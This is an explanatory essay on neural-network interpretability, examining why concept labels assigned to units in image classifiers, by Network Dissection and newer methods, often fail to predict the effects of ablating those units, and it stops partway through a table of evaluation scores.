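# Why concept labels on vision neurons fail to predict the effects of editing those neurons

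## Units, concept labels and edits: what a label is expected to predict

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "bedroom" or "tow truck". The network computes many thousands of intermediate numbers before it produces an answer. Researchers in interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have long named the components that produce these numbers. They collect the images that make a component respond most strongly, and if nearly all of them show a bed, they call the component a bed detector.

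People naturally read such a name as a prediction that switching off the bed detector should make the classifier worse at scenes with beds and no worse at everything else. Experiments have partly confirmed this. They have also found some components whose removal harms classes unrelated to the name, and others whose removal does almost no harm. How much these results count against the name depends on what the name was meant to say.

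### From the image to a class score

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue). In a convolutional network, the type used in most experiments on labelled units, each layer slides a set of small filters over the grid it receives. Each filter produces one number at every position, high where the local pattern matches the filter and low elsewhere. These numbers form the filter's activation map, a coarse picture of where the pattern appears in the photograph. The filter and its map together are a unit, also called a "neuron" or "channel". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" more broadly, for any single number that a network computes from its input, including weighted mixtures of neurons. The simplest case is one channel of one layer.

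*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) analyzes VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers. The last of these layers has 512 units, each with a 14 by 14 map of activations, so it represents a photograph as about 100,000 numbers. Bau and colleagues write $a_u(x,p)$ for the activation of unit $u$ at position $p$ in image $x$. Nobody decides beforehand what a unit should respond to. The training images were labeled with 365 kinds of scene and no objects, yet some units came to respond to trees.

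Later layers receive a unit's activation through weights. With positions left out, a unit $v$ in the next layer computes

$$a_v = \max\Big(0,\; b_v + \sum_u w_{vu}\, a_u\Big)$$

where $b_v$ is a constant (the bias) and $w_{vu}$ is the weight from $u$ to $v$. The maximum with zero, known as ReLU, discards negative totals. A positive weight means that activity in $u$ raises $v$; a negative weight means that it lowers $v$. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call a later neuron that relies on an earlier one its client. In InceptionV1, the classifier they studied, a car unit gets its input from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, which makes it a client of the units for both. A unit normally has many clients, and the images that excite the unit do not fix the weights that lead out of it.

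The final layer gives each class $k$ a score, called a logit $z_k$, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding five to all of them does not change the prediction. Editing the network can therefore make it misclassify a bedroom photograph either by lowering the logit for "bedroom" below that of another class or by raising another class's logit above it.

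An edit is a deliberate change to a unit's value or weights that leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Examples include amplifying a unit or replacing its activation with the one it had on another image. The most common edit is ablation, which removes the unit's contribution. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ablate a unit by setting its incoming weights and bias to zero. Bau and colleagues force its output to zero and do not retrain the network afterwards. In a plain convolutional layer, both procedures make the unit's activation map zero for every photograph, whether or not the photograph contains the labeled concept.

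### Three claims behind one name

A concept label is the name of the visual concept that best matches a unit's strong activations. Network Dissection, the best-known labelling procedure, picks the name from a fixed list; some newer procedures have a language model write it. Either way, a researcher who labels a unit "wheel" may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim, the accompaniment claim, is that most photographs that strongly excite the unit have a wheel in the region that excites it. Looking through the top-ranked images is enough to check this, but the claim could also hold for a unit that actually responds to the asphalt under parked cars.

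A stronger claim is that wheels trigger the activation, and testing it requires changing the picture. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to remove the labelled object from a photograph and measure how far the unit's activation falls. A unit that responds to asphalt would fail this test, since it would still respond to the road after the wheels were removed. (They call this procedure ablation too, but it changes the photograph and leaves the network intact.) *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a related check of whether the proposed concept strongly activates the unit. Feature visualization, which Olah and colleagues rely on, adjusts an image step by step to raise one unit's activation. Everything in the finished image is there because it made the unit fire more, and they rightly count that as evidence of cause. But all of these tests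 measure the picture's effect on the unit, which leaves the unit's effect on the rest of the network untested.

The use claim is that activity in the unit makes the network behave as if a wheel were there. Edits concern only this claim. Studying images cannot settle it, because it is about how the unit affects the logits.

The difference is easy to write down. Cut the network at the unit's layer, and in a slightly simplified version of the notation of Oikarinen and colleagues its output is

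$$f(x) = g\big(a_u(x),\, a_{-u}(x)\big)$$

where $a_{-u}(x)$ stands for all the other units in the layer and $g$ for the layers that follow. An input-based explanation describes the function $x \mapsto a_u(x)$, that is, which pictures excite the unit. An output-based explanation describes $z \mapsto g(z, a_{-u}(x))$: what the network's output becomes when an experimenter puts the value $z$ in the unit's place. Ablation is the case $z = 0$. The accompaniment and trigger claims are about the first function and the use claim is about the second, and one can alter $g$ as much as one likes without touching $a_u$. Oikarinen and colleagues report that most existing explanations are input-based. They consider the output-based kind equally important, and they allow that a single unit may need a different explanation for each.

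The best reason to expect a label to predict the effects of edits is that training adjusts the weights into a unit and the weights out of it together, to reduce the same classification errors. A unit that responds to wheels plausibly ends up with outgoing weights that help the network classify wheeled things. This is a reasonable guess about what training tends to produce, but it needs checking. Bau and colleagues ask whether a unit that activates on trees has a causal role or whether the match is a spurious correlation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, are more suspicious. They write that pictures of what most activates a neuron encourage several assumptions, including that the neuron is responsible for a clearly delineated part of the network's behaviour.

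A label can partly describe when a neuron activates and still fail to predict the effect of editing it, as a study of a language model shows. GPT-4 had written short explanations for some 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a smaller and older text model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) sampled 300 of the explanations that scored highest by GPT-4's own measure. The neurons activated on 64% of the text that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered half of the text that activated the neurons. The paper then tested whether explanations could pick out the neurons the model uses for a task, such as naming a country's capital. That test replaced the activations of "location" neurons with their values for a different country and checked whether the model then named that country's capital. On most tasks, neurons picked by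 their explanations had about as much effect as neurons picked at random.

This is weaker evidence against labels than it seems, because the explanations described the activations poorly. The experiment therefore doesn't show what accurate explanations would have predicted. Huang and colleagues also selected neurons by how closely their measured activation tracked the concept, and changing these neurons had far larger effects. Properly measured, the match between activation and concept did carry information about which neurons the network uses. However, this result was for groups of hundreds of neurons, and they found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

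### The prediction, and who writes it

For a classifier the use claim becomes a prediction about classes. A label $c$ implies a set of classes $S(c)$ that should suffer when the unit is gone, and all classes outside $S(c)$ should stay as they were. The measure of suffering is the class accuracy drop, which Zhou and colleagues compute for every class on images held back from training:

$$\Delta_k(u) = A_k^{\text{before}} - A_k^{\text{after}}$$

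Here $A_k$ is the percentage of images of class $k$ that the network classifies correctly, measured before and after ablating unit $u$. If accuracy on bedrooms goes from 60% to 45%, the drop is 15 percentage points. A negative drop is a gain, and Zhou and colleagues saw slight gains in a few classes. A change in accuracy on class $k$ is an on-label effect if $k$ belongs to $S(c)$ and an off-label effect if it does not.

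Ablating a concept should remove the distinctions that depend on it and preserve the others. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks (2022)* tests both predictions with made-up categories, in which a "blick" differs from a "dax" in shape and from a "slup" in layout. With layout ablated, a model should no longer be able to tell a blick from a slup, but it should still tell a blick from a dax. Because the experimenters invented the categories, they knew which distinctions depended on which concept.

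With photographs, somebody has to decide which classes depend on beds, because the label "bed" does not name them. Bedrooms surely belong in the set, and hotel rooms probably do, but hospital wards and furniture shops are debatable. The formal literature also leaves this choice to the experimenter. In *Causal Abstraction (2023)*, an experimenter who erases a concept must explicitly pair it with some degraded ability, for instance "dog" with bad captions for pictures of dogs. Vague labels make the choice harder. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations, and asked whether a neuron for "pizza and related food items" should respond to all Italian food or to the ingredients of a pizza.

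The set $S(c)$ of classes expected to suffer also needs to be fixed before the result is known, because a sufficiently generous reader can connect most labels with most classes afterwards. Zhou and colleagues describe a unit sensitive to trade signs on a white background whose ablation hurt the classes "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". The connection is obvious in hindsight, since all three tend to have lettering on them, but it is less clear that anyone would have listed those three classes beforehand. Making $S(c)$ very wide doesn't solve the problem, because the ablation would then be expected to hurt every class added.

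Predicting damage to images instead of classes could avoid part of the problem. In the strongest hypothesis that Leavitt and Morcos formulate, ablating neurons selective for a feature, such as curves, should lower accuracy on samples that contain the feature, and ablating more selective neurons should lower it more. A prediction about bed neurons would then not cover a bedroom photographed from the bed, with no bed in view. Testing such predictions requires annotating every test image for the feature, whereas measuring class accuracy needs only the class labels that the test set already has.

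Zhou and colleagues used 50 ImageNet test images per class, so a class's accuracy moves by two percentage points when one image changes between correct and incorrect. With their scene photographs, at 200 per class, it moves by half a point. "Stay as they were" therefore has to mean "change by no more than a few photographs", and among a thousand classes, a few will shift slightly for no meaningful reason.

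### A wheel unit with three outcomes

Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes and 50 test images per class has a unit labelled "wheel". Before ablating the unit, someone writes down $S(\text{wheel})$, which contains bicycle, tractor and pickup truck, the classifier's only three classes of wheeled things. The numbers below are invented, and every class not listed has a drop of zero.

| Class | In the predicted set? | Only vehicles suffer | Nothing suffers | Vehicles and beagles suffer |
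|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | yes | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Tractor | yes | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Pickup truck | yes | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Teapot | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beagle | no | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Average over all 1,000 classes | | 0.036 | 0 | 0.050 |

If the edit lowers accuracy only on vehicle classes, the label has predicted its effect about as well as a label can. The label identifies the affected classes, though it doesn't indicate that accuracy would fall twice as much for bicycles as for pickup trucks.

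If ablating the unit doesn't hurt performance, that is evidence against the use claim but not against the other two. The unit may still respond to wheels every time. Later layers may give it little weight, or other units may supply the same information. Bau and colleagues found that several concepts, including "airplane", were each matched by more than one unit in the same layer. Ablating one unit tests whether the network needs that unit while the others still work, which is a narrower question than whether the network uses information about wheels.

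In the outcome with the beagles, every on-label prediction was correct, but the edit also caused errors that the label gave no reason to check for. One possible explanation is that the unit may also respond to something unrelated to its label, as one InceptionV1 unit responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Seven misclassified beagles in 50,000 photographs barely change the average over all classes. An experimenter who tests only the vehicle classes will get the same results as if the edit had affected only vehicles.

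## How Network Dissection assigns a label, and what its score leaves out

A "wheel" label gives no reason to check whether editing the unit affects how the network handles beagles, partly because of how the label is assigned. A layer can have hundreds of units, so researchers usually label them with a program. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the procedure of that name, and Bau and colleagues revised it for their 2020 study of VGG-16. Both versions measure how well a unit's activation map outlines each concept on a fixed list, such as a bed or a wheel, and label the unit with the concept its map outlines best.

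### From activation map to name

The procedure needs photographs with masks, which mark the pixels that show each concept. It doesn't train or alter the network. For a single unit, it works as follows:

1. Pass every photograph through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Pool the activations from all positions in all photographs, and set a threshold $t_u$ that only the highest exceed. The 2017 version lets through the top 0.5%, the 2020 version the top 1%.
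3. Enlarge each map to the size of the masks by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring values with weighted averages.
4. Mark every position above the threshold as active and every other position as inactive.
5. Compare the active region with the mask of each concept in turn, and compute an IoU for each.
6. Keep the concept with the highest IoU. The unit counts as a detector for that concept only if the score exceeds 0.04.

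IoU, or intersection over union, is the area where the active region and the concept overlap, divided by the area that either of them covers. In the notation of the 2020 version,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{P}_{x,p}\big[s_c(x,p)=1 \ \text{and}\ a_u(x,p) > t_u\big]}{\mathbb{P}_{x,p}\big[s_c(x,p)=1 \ \text{or}\ a_u(x,p) > t_u\big]}$$

where $s_c(x,p)$ is 1 if the mask for concept $c$ covers position $p$ of photograph $x$, and $\mathbb{P}_{x,p}$ is the fraction of all positions in all photographs for which the condition holds. A unit thus gets one score per concept for the whole collection of photographs.

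The 2017 version of Network Dissection takes its masks from Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues made by merging five existing ones. Its 1,197 concepts are scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Not every photograph in Broden has every type of label, so they computed the IoU for a texture, for example, only on photographs with texture labels. For the 2020 version, a segmentation network (one trained to mark which pixels belong to which object) produced masks for 1,825 concepts. Most of these are parts, because Bau and colleagues also counted the top, bottom, left and right half of each object as concepts. The segmentation network made many mistakes, with a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects, so when the region where a unit is active doesn't match the mask, the mask may be wrong.

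### What a score of 0.09 means

Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has the label "airplane", with an IoU of 0.09. To see what this implies, let $A$ be the unit's total active area, $C$ the total area of the concept and $O$ their overlap. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{O}{A + C - O} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{O}{A} = \frac{\mathrm{IoU}\,(1 + C/A)}{1 + \mathrm{IoU}}$$

The ratio $O/A$ is the share of a unit's active area that lies on the concept. If airplanes cover as much area as unit 150's active region, that share is $0.09 \times 2 / 1.09$, or about 17%. Under the same assumption, a unit that just reaches the cut-off of 0.04 has about 8% of its active area on its concept.

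These shares are low but well above chance. The 2020 threshold makes every unit active at 1% of positions, so if the two areas are equal, airplanes also fill 1% of positions. A region placed at random would then have 1% of its area on airplanes, and unit 150's active region would have seventeen times that.

The sizes need not be equal, though, and the same score of 0.09 fits very different units:

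| Concept area relative to active area | Share of active area on the concept | Share of the concept that is active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 times | 9% | 100% |
| equal | 17% | 17% |
| 5 times | 50% | 10% |
| 11 times | 100% | 9% |

In the top row, the unit is active on every pixel of a small concept. Most of its active area is still outside the concept, because the threshold always counts 1% of positions as active and the concept fills only 0.09% of all positions. Even so, the unit's strongest activations could all be on the concept. In the bottom row, the unit is active only on the concept but covers just a small part of it.

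A unit's score can't exceed the smaller of two areas, the active area and the concept's area, divided by the larger. With the active area fixed at 1% of all positions, a concept that fills less than 0.04% or more than 25% of them can't pass the cut-off, however well the unit detects it. If sky took up 30% of the photographs, a unit active only on sky would score at most 0.033 and would not count as a sky detector. A low score can therefore mean that the unit matches the concept badly, or only that the concept is much smaller or larger than the active region. The map's resolution also limits the score, because VGG-16's last convolutional layer has one activation for every block of 16 by 16 pixels, and interpolation smooths the map without adding detail.

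*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) measured these quantities separately for the last layer of ResNet18, another classifier, using the 0.5% threshold. Network Dissection's labels had a mean IoU of 0.05. On average, 14% of a unit's active area lay on the labelled concept (standard deviation 17 percentage points), and the active area covered 15% of the concept.

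The active area outside the concept could be a blurred margin around each airplane, or it could lie in photographs with no airplane. IoU counts both the same way, but only the second kind exposes unrelated classes to damage when the unit is edited. The ResNet18 measurements suggest that the second kind is common. Of the photographs in which a unit exceeded its threshold, on average only 14% had any active area on the labelled concept.

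### Evidence that the names fit

Unit 150 identifies airplanes well in new photographs despite its low IoU. Five of VGG-16's 365 scene classes relate to aviation, such as "runway" and "hangar", but none is "airplane". Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by object, whose 1,000 classes include two for airplanes ("airliner" and "warplane"). They classified a photograph as an airplane if the unit's highest activation in it exceeded 23.4. This rule reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on everything else) of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

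The result is good evidence that the name describes something real about the unit. The test is more forgiving than IoU, because the unit only has to respond strongly somewhere in the photograph, not trace the airplane's outline. Because the two airplane classes together count as much as the other 998 combined, the figure doesn't show how many of the photographs above 23.4 contain no airplane.

People also tend to accept the labels, at least in later layers. In 2017 Bau and colleagues showed raters the 15 image patches that most excited each unit of AlexNet, an older network trained on scenes, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. The comparison covered only units for which raters had already accepted a human-written description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the Network Dissection labels, against 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, where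 units respond to colours and simple textures, the figures were 37% and 82%.

With more than a thousand candidate names, one of them might fit almost any pattern by luck. Network Dissection tested this by replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of the same units (a random rotation of the layer). When the mixtures were labeled the same way, the number of distinct concepts matched by at least one of them was 80% lower than for the original units. The mixtures had the same chance of a lucky match, so luck can't account for most of the original labels.

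IoU is also better than some simpler scores for choosing among names. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a unit is shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and is active only on the dogs and the cat, so the right name is "pet". If the score is the share of activating pictures that show the concept, "animal" ties with "pet". If the score is the share of the concept's pictures that activate the unit, "dog" and "cat" tie with "pet". "Pet" has the highest IoU, at 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat". They also tested 18 scores for this kind of bias by removing half of a concept's labels, or adding wrong ones, and checking whether the score dropped. IoU was one of five that passed both tests. Asking raters about the most activating images did not pass, because raters accept names that are too broad.

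All of this supports using labels to describe what excites a unit and using IoU to rank those labels. But the top-ranked label can still be a poor match, and the procedure discards a lot of information by choosing only one.

### What the procedure discards

Network Dissection keeps one concept per unit, even when several pass the cut-off. Because Broden's concept masks overlap, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black", and a unit that is active there scores higher on all three. Small differences can decide which label is kept, even though "cat" predicts damage to a few classes and "black" predicts damage to classes across the whole list. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report a unit that the procedure labelled "crosswalk" and people labelled "horizontal lines". Both labels fit the images, but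 an experimenter given the first would check street scenes after an ablation and have no reason to check staircases or window blinds. Compositional labels keep more of this information by joining concepts into a formula such as "A or B". However, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, found that 10–40% of the formulas from the usual search were not the best available when concepts overlapped.

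The threshold removes 99% or more of the activation map from consideration. An ablation also removes the moderate activations, which played no part in choosing the name. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much these matter. They ablated every channel of ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation image. (The loss measures how little probability the network gives to the correct class.) They then ranked the images by how strongly each had activated the channel:

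| Most activating images included | Average share of the channel's total impact |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

The 0.2% of images that activate the channel most strongly matter about seven or eight times as much as the average image, but there are so few of them that they account for only about 1.5% of the impact. One channel in a late layer activated strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. A label based on its top images would be about snow, but ablating the channel would also remove its signal on the dog-like animals.

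These shares probably overstate the problem for class accuracy. Oikarinen and Weng add up the absolute sizes of the changes, so a large part of the total can come from many tiny shifts in probability that don't change any prediction. They also rank whole images, whereas Network Dissection selects positions, and the top 1% of positions may be spread over far more than 1% of the images. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) tests ranges of activation directly. Masking the highest activations changed predictions about as much as masking lower ranges, which should not happen if the network recognised concepts by the highest activations alone.

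Some of the activations that the threshold removes are uninformative. La Rosa and colleagues divided the activations of each ResNet18 unit into five ranges and searched for the best label in each. In the lowest range, 93% of units got default labels such as "black or blue or grey", as did units in untrained networks. These labels almost never appeared in the upper three ranges. The informative activations that the threshold removes are therefore mostly those in the middle. Lowering the threshold also changed the labels, making some categories more common and others rarer. The limit on IoU would produce such a shift by itself, since a larger active region raises the highest possible score for large concepts and lowers it for small ones.

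Network Dissection cannot label a unit with a concept that is missing from its annotations. Bau and colleagues noted in 2017 that a unit matching an understandable concept scores badly if Broden lacks that concept. In other cases the unit gets the nearest available name, which can be more misleading than no name. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a unit that is active on grass near animals but not on grass without animals. Silencing a unit changes little in photographs where it was hardly active, so silencing this one should impair recognition only in scenes with animals. The closest single word, "grass", would lead an experimenter to expect worse recognition of lawns and golf courses too.

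Network Dissection also doesn't examine the layers after the unit. Multiplying a unit's output by ten raises its threshold tenfold, so the active region, IoU and label stay the same, but the next layer receives ten times the signal and ablating the unit removes ten times as much. Conversely, the rotation experiment shows how labels can change while the network's output stays the same. Adjusting the next layer to undo the rotation would produce exactly the original output for every photograph, although the network would still have lost most of its distinct labels.

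### Newer labelling methods

Most later work has gone into replacing the fixed list of concepts. MILAN, the method that *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduced, writes a short phrase instead. Its developers had people describe what the most activating image regions of some 20,000 units had in common, and trained a captioning model on the answers. For a new unit, MILAN looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

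$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of top regions from 15 images and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The first term favours phrases that people would use for these regions, and the second penalises phrases that they would use for almost any unit. MILAN's phrases agreed better with human descriptions than Network Dissection's labels did on all four networks in the comparison. It still relies on the highest activations and usually settles on one idea: for a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes, it left out the cupcakes. It also depends on its collection of human descriptions, which, as *CoSy* (2024) notes, limits its use on other kinds of images.

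CLIP-Dissect replaces such a collection with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. CLIP scores how well each phrase on a list fits each image, so a researcher can add phrases without drawing any masks. In the setting that Oikarinen and Weng examined, CLIP-Dissect considers only the 100 images that activate a neuron most, the same 0.2% that accounted for 1.5% of the impact in ResNet-50.

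Other methods use a language model to generate the names. Describe-and-Dissect captions the most activating image crops and uses a language model to summarise the captions. LINE repeats a loop in which a language model proposes a concept, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures is returned to the language model as the concept's score. In one case, this changed the label from "pool table" to "weightlifting". Zaigrajew and colleagues report that on average 25% of the winning labels were not on the initial list of ImageNet class names, so a fixed list does miss concepts that activate units more strongly. They also warn that for a unit with several unrelated meanings, the loop may follow only one of them. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether vision-language models produce better labels when they are also given contrasting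 examples.

Unlike these methods, the linear explanations of Oikarinen and Weng use the full range of a unit's activations to describe it. They describe a unit as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as 2.8 times "snowmobile" plus 2.6 times "ski", with weights fitted to the unit's activations on all the images in a training set. This captures secondary concepts and moderate activations, but the fit does not use the layers after the unit.

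SemanticLens does take those layers into account. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), Dreyer, Berend and colleagues compute a relevance score that estimates how much each unit contributed to a particular prediction, and they report it alongside the label. The label still comes from cropped versions of the images that most activate the unit.

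## How selective labelled units are when all images are counted

A label is unlikely to predict the effect of an edit if it is wrong about when the unit is active. Most labels come from the images that activate a unit most strongly, so checking them requires looking at the unit's activity across all images.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) studied the selectivity of about 5,200 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and recorded how strongly each one activated each unit. They applied several measures of selectivity to these units, and the measures disagreed widely.

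### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

Their main example is unit 1199 in layer fc6, a fully connected layer, where a unit has a single value per image instead of a map. Of the 60 photographs that activate this unit most, 59 show monarch butterflies. That is a share of 0.98, well above the 0.75 that earlier work had required of an "object detector". The unit also has a high class selectivity, which compares its mean activation $\mu_c$ on one class with its mean activation $\mu_{\neg c}$ on all other images:

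$$\text{class selectivity} = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_{\neg c}}{\mu_c + \mu_{\neg c}}$$

Unit 1199 scores 0.92, so monarchs activate it on average 24 times as strongly as other photographs do.

AlexNet correctly classified 1,241 monarch photographs, however, and the 59 in the top 60 are only 5% of them. Another 72 don't activate the unit at all, and the rest are spread over the whole range in between. Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies but also lets in other images. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness,

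$$J = r + s - 1$$

where the recall $r$ is the share of monarchs above the threshold and the specificity $s$ is the share of all other images below it. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect detector gives 1. Unit 1199 reaches 0.82, but they report that more than 99% of the images above that threshold are not monarchs. Their other figures imply slightly less. Since 72 monarchs give no activation, $r$ is at most 94%, so at most 12% of the other images can lie above the threshold. That is still up to 88,000 photographs, or about 98.7% of everything above it.

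No unit did much better. The best one picked out 8% of the images in its class, again monarchs, without including any image from another class. Gale and colleagues concluded that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers.

Class selectivity rated units as more selective than the other measures did. In layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined scored above 0.9 on it, but only 14 had more than 90% of their top 60 images from one class. Because class selectivity compares averages, a unit that responds to only one image gets a perfect score for that image's class. The measure also barely separates a unit's best class from its second best, which averaged 0.848 and 0.831 in fc7. One unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", while the most common class among its top images was "orangutan", at 14%. These scores give almost as much reason to expect that editing the unit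 would damage chainsaw recognition as maypole recognition.

### Units labelled "bus"

The butterfly unit got its name from its top images, not from Network Dissection. Gale and colleagues did not run Network Dissection themselves, but they tested 49 units that Zhou, Bau and colleagues had published as bus detectors, all with an IoU of at least 0.04. The units came from VGG-16 and from two versions of GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The test set had 100 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Three of these classes are buses (school bus, trolleybus and minibus), so 300 of the 100,000 photographs counted as buses.

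| Network and training images | IoU for "bus" | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images | Buses among the top 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 0.15 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53 |
| VGG-16, scenes | 0.15 | 131.9 | 16.1 | 45 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.08 | 125.7 | 22.0 | 58 |

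All 49 units responded more strongly on average to buses than to other images, but none had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most. IoU was a fair guide to selectivity in VGG-16, where the number of buses in the top 100 fell from about 50 for the two units with the highest IoU to 12 or fewer for units at the cut-off. It was a poor guide in the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, where the unit with the highest IoU had no buses in its top 100.

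These results are less bad than they look. Buses make up 0.3% of the photographs, so a unit with 45 of them in its top 100 has 150 times as many as chance would give it. The test also treats each photograph as showing only what its class names. A street scene filed under "traffic light" may well have a bus in it, and then a unit that finds the bus gets a false alarm here and a hit under Network Dissection, which compares pixels. The counts therefore understate how well the units match their label, by an unknown amount. (For the butterfly unit this kind of mismatch explains little. ImageNet has five other butterfly classes with at most 1,300 photographs each, far too few to account for most of the images above the threshold.)

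The VGG-16 unit in the second row responds on average eight times as strongly to bus images as to other images, but there are 332 times as many other images. Multiplying each mean by the number of images gives buses about 2% of the unit's total activation. Ablating the unit also removes the other 98% or so, which comes from images labelled as something else.

### What rarity does to these numbers

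A false alarm share above 98% sounds damning for the butterfly unit, but most of it follows from how rare monarchs are. Only one in 581 of the photographs shows one. Suppose a unit had a recall of 90% and a specificity of 90%, which most people would call a good detector. Its threshold would let through 1,117 monarchs and 72,030 other images, and the share of false alarms would be

$$\frac{72{,}030}{1{,}117 + 72{,}030} \approx 98.5\%$$

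The unit would need a specificity above 99.8% to bring that share below half at the same recall. Informedness makes the problem worse because it weights recall and specificity equally however rare the class is, and so favours a low threshold. Only 2% of the top 60 images are false alarms, but that stricter threshold misses 95% of the monarchs. The criticism of unit 1199 that still holds is that no threshold gives both few false alarms and few missed monarchs. This is a strong reason not to read its activation as "there is a monarch in this picture".

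Rarity matters less when the label is used to predict the effect of an edit. The class accuracy drop is a percentage within each class, so a large class doesn't outweigh a small one. The relevant figure is the share of each class that activates the unit, which for the imaginary 90/90 detector is 90% of monarchs and on average 10% of everything else. If the later layers relied on the unit equally for every image, ablating it would lower accuracy most for monarchs, the class the label names.

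Neither the label nor the specificity would show which classes the other 72,030 photographs come from. They could be spread evenly over the remaining classes, at about one image in ten from each, and the damage to any one class would then probably be small. Or they could be every photograph in a hundred classes and none in the rest. The recall, specificity and informedness are the same in both cases, but in the second, a hundred classes that the label doesn't name are even more exposed to the edit than the monarchs. Gale and colleagues suspect that unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. If so, the images above its threshold are unlikely to be spread evenly.

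### Generating the concept, or removing it

Counting photographs can't show that the butterfly itself triggers the activation. Two recent methods test such claims by generating the concept or removing it.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* introduces SIEVE, a method that tests a label by generating pictures of it with a text-to-image model. SIEVE counts how often these pictures activate the unit above a threshold that only 1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs exceed. For one unit in ResNet-18, the top images had suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Generated pictures of the first exceeded the threshold 26% of the time and pictures of the second 98%, so the top images had suggested one bad label and one good one.

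In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, an average of 45% of the pictures generated from Network Dissection labels pushed the unit above its threshold, compared with 55 to 58% for CLIP-Dissect labels (depending on the list of candidate concepts) and 86% for SIEVE's own labels. Ordinary photographs exceed the threshold 1% of the time, so even the Network Dissection labels usually name something relevant, although more than half of the pictures generated from them fell short. Some of these failures may come from the generator, whose pictures differ from photographs. The rate for CLIP-Dissect labels fell to 43% when the network under study was trained on satellite images, which the generator renders poorly.

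SIEVE's 86% is not fairly comparable with the other figures, because SIEVE discards labels that score below the average on this same test and then recomputes the average from the rest. It also excludes units without a clear preference, meaning those whose 99th-percentile activation is less than ten times their median. When no labels were discarded, SIEVE's rate was 73%, still a clear improvement on CLIP-Dissect. When the selection of units and the grouping of similar top images were also removed, the rate was 46%, about the same as Network Dissection's.

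Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from photographs that strongly activated units in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. Removing the volcano reduced the "volcano" unit's activation almost to zero, and removing the steam train had the same effect on the "steam train" unit. Removing or altering a barometer reduced its unit's activation by less.

This is the most direct evidence that a labelled object triggers a unit, but so far there are only selected examples and no average over units. The editing model sometimes left the object in place or changed something else. One unit became more active in one of its six edited photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues also warn that the edited picture sometimes has a different resolution from the original, which may itself lower the activation. Removing an unrelated object of similar size from the same photograph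 would separate the effect of the concept from that of the editing, but the published examples lack this control.

### Scores that count both kinds of error

SIEVE counts only how often the concept activates the unit, so a label that is too narrow can pass its test, while raters who see only the top images can accept one that is too broad.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often common scores miss such errors. They used two sanity checks, one that removes half of a concept's labels and one that adds wrong labels. A score passed if it decreased for more than 90% of units in both checks, and did the same in simulations with ideal units.

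| Score | Units whose score fell, concept too narrow | Units whose score fell, concept too broad |
|---|---|---|
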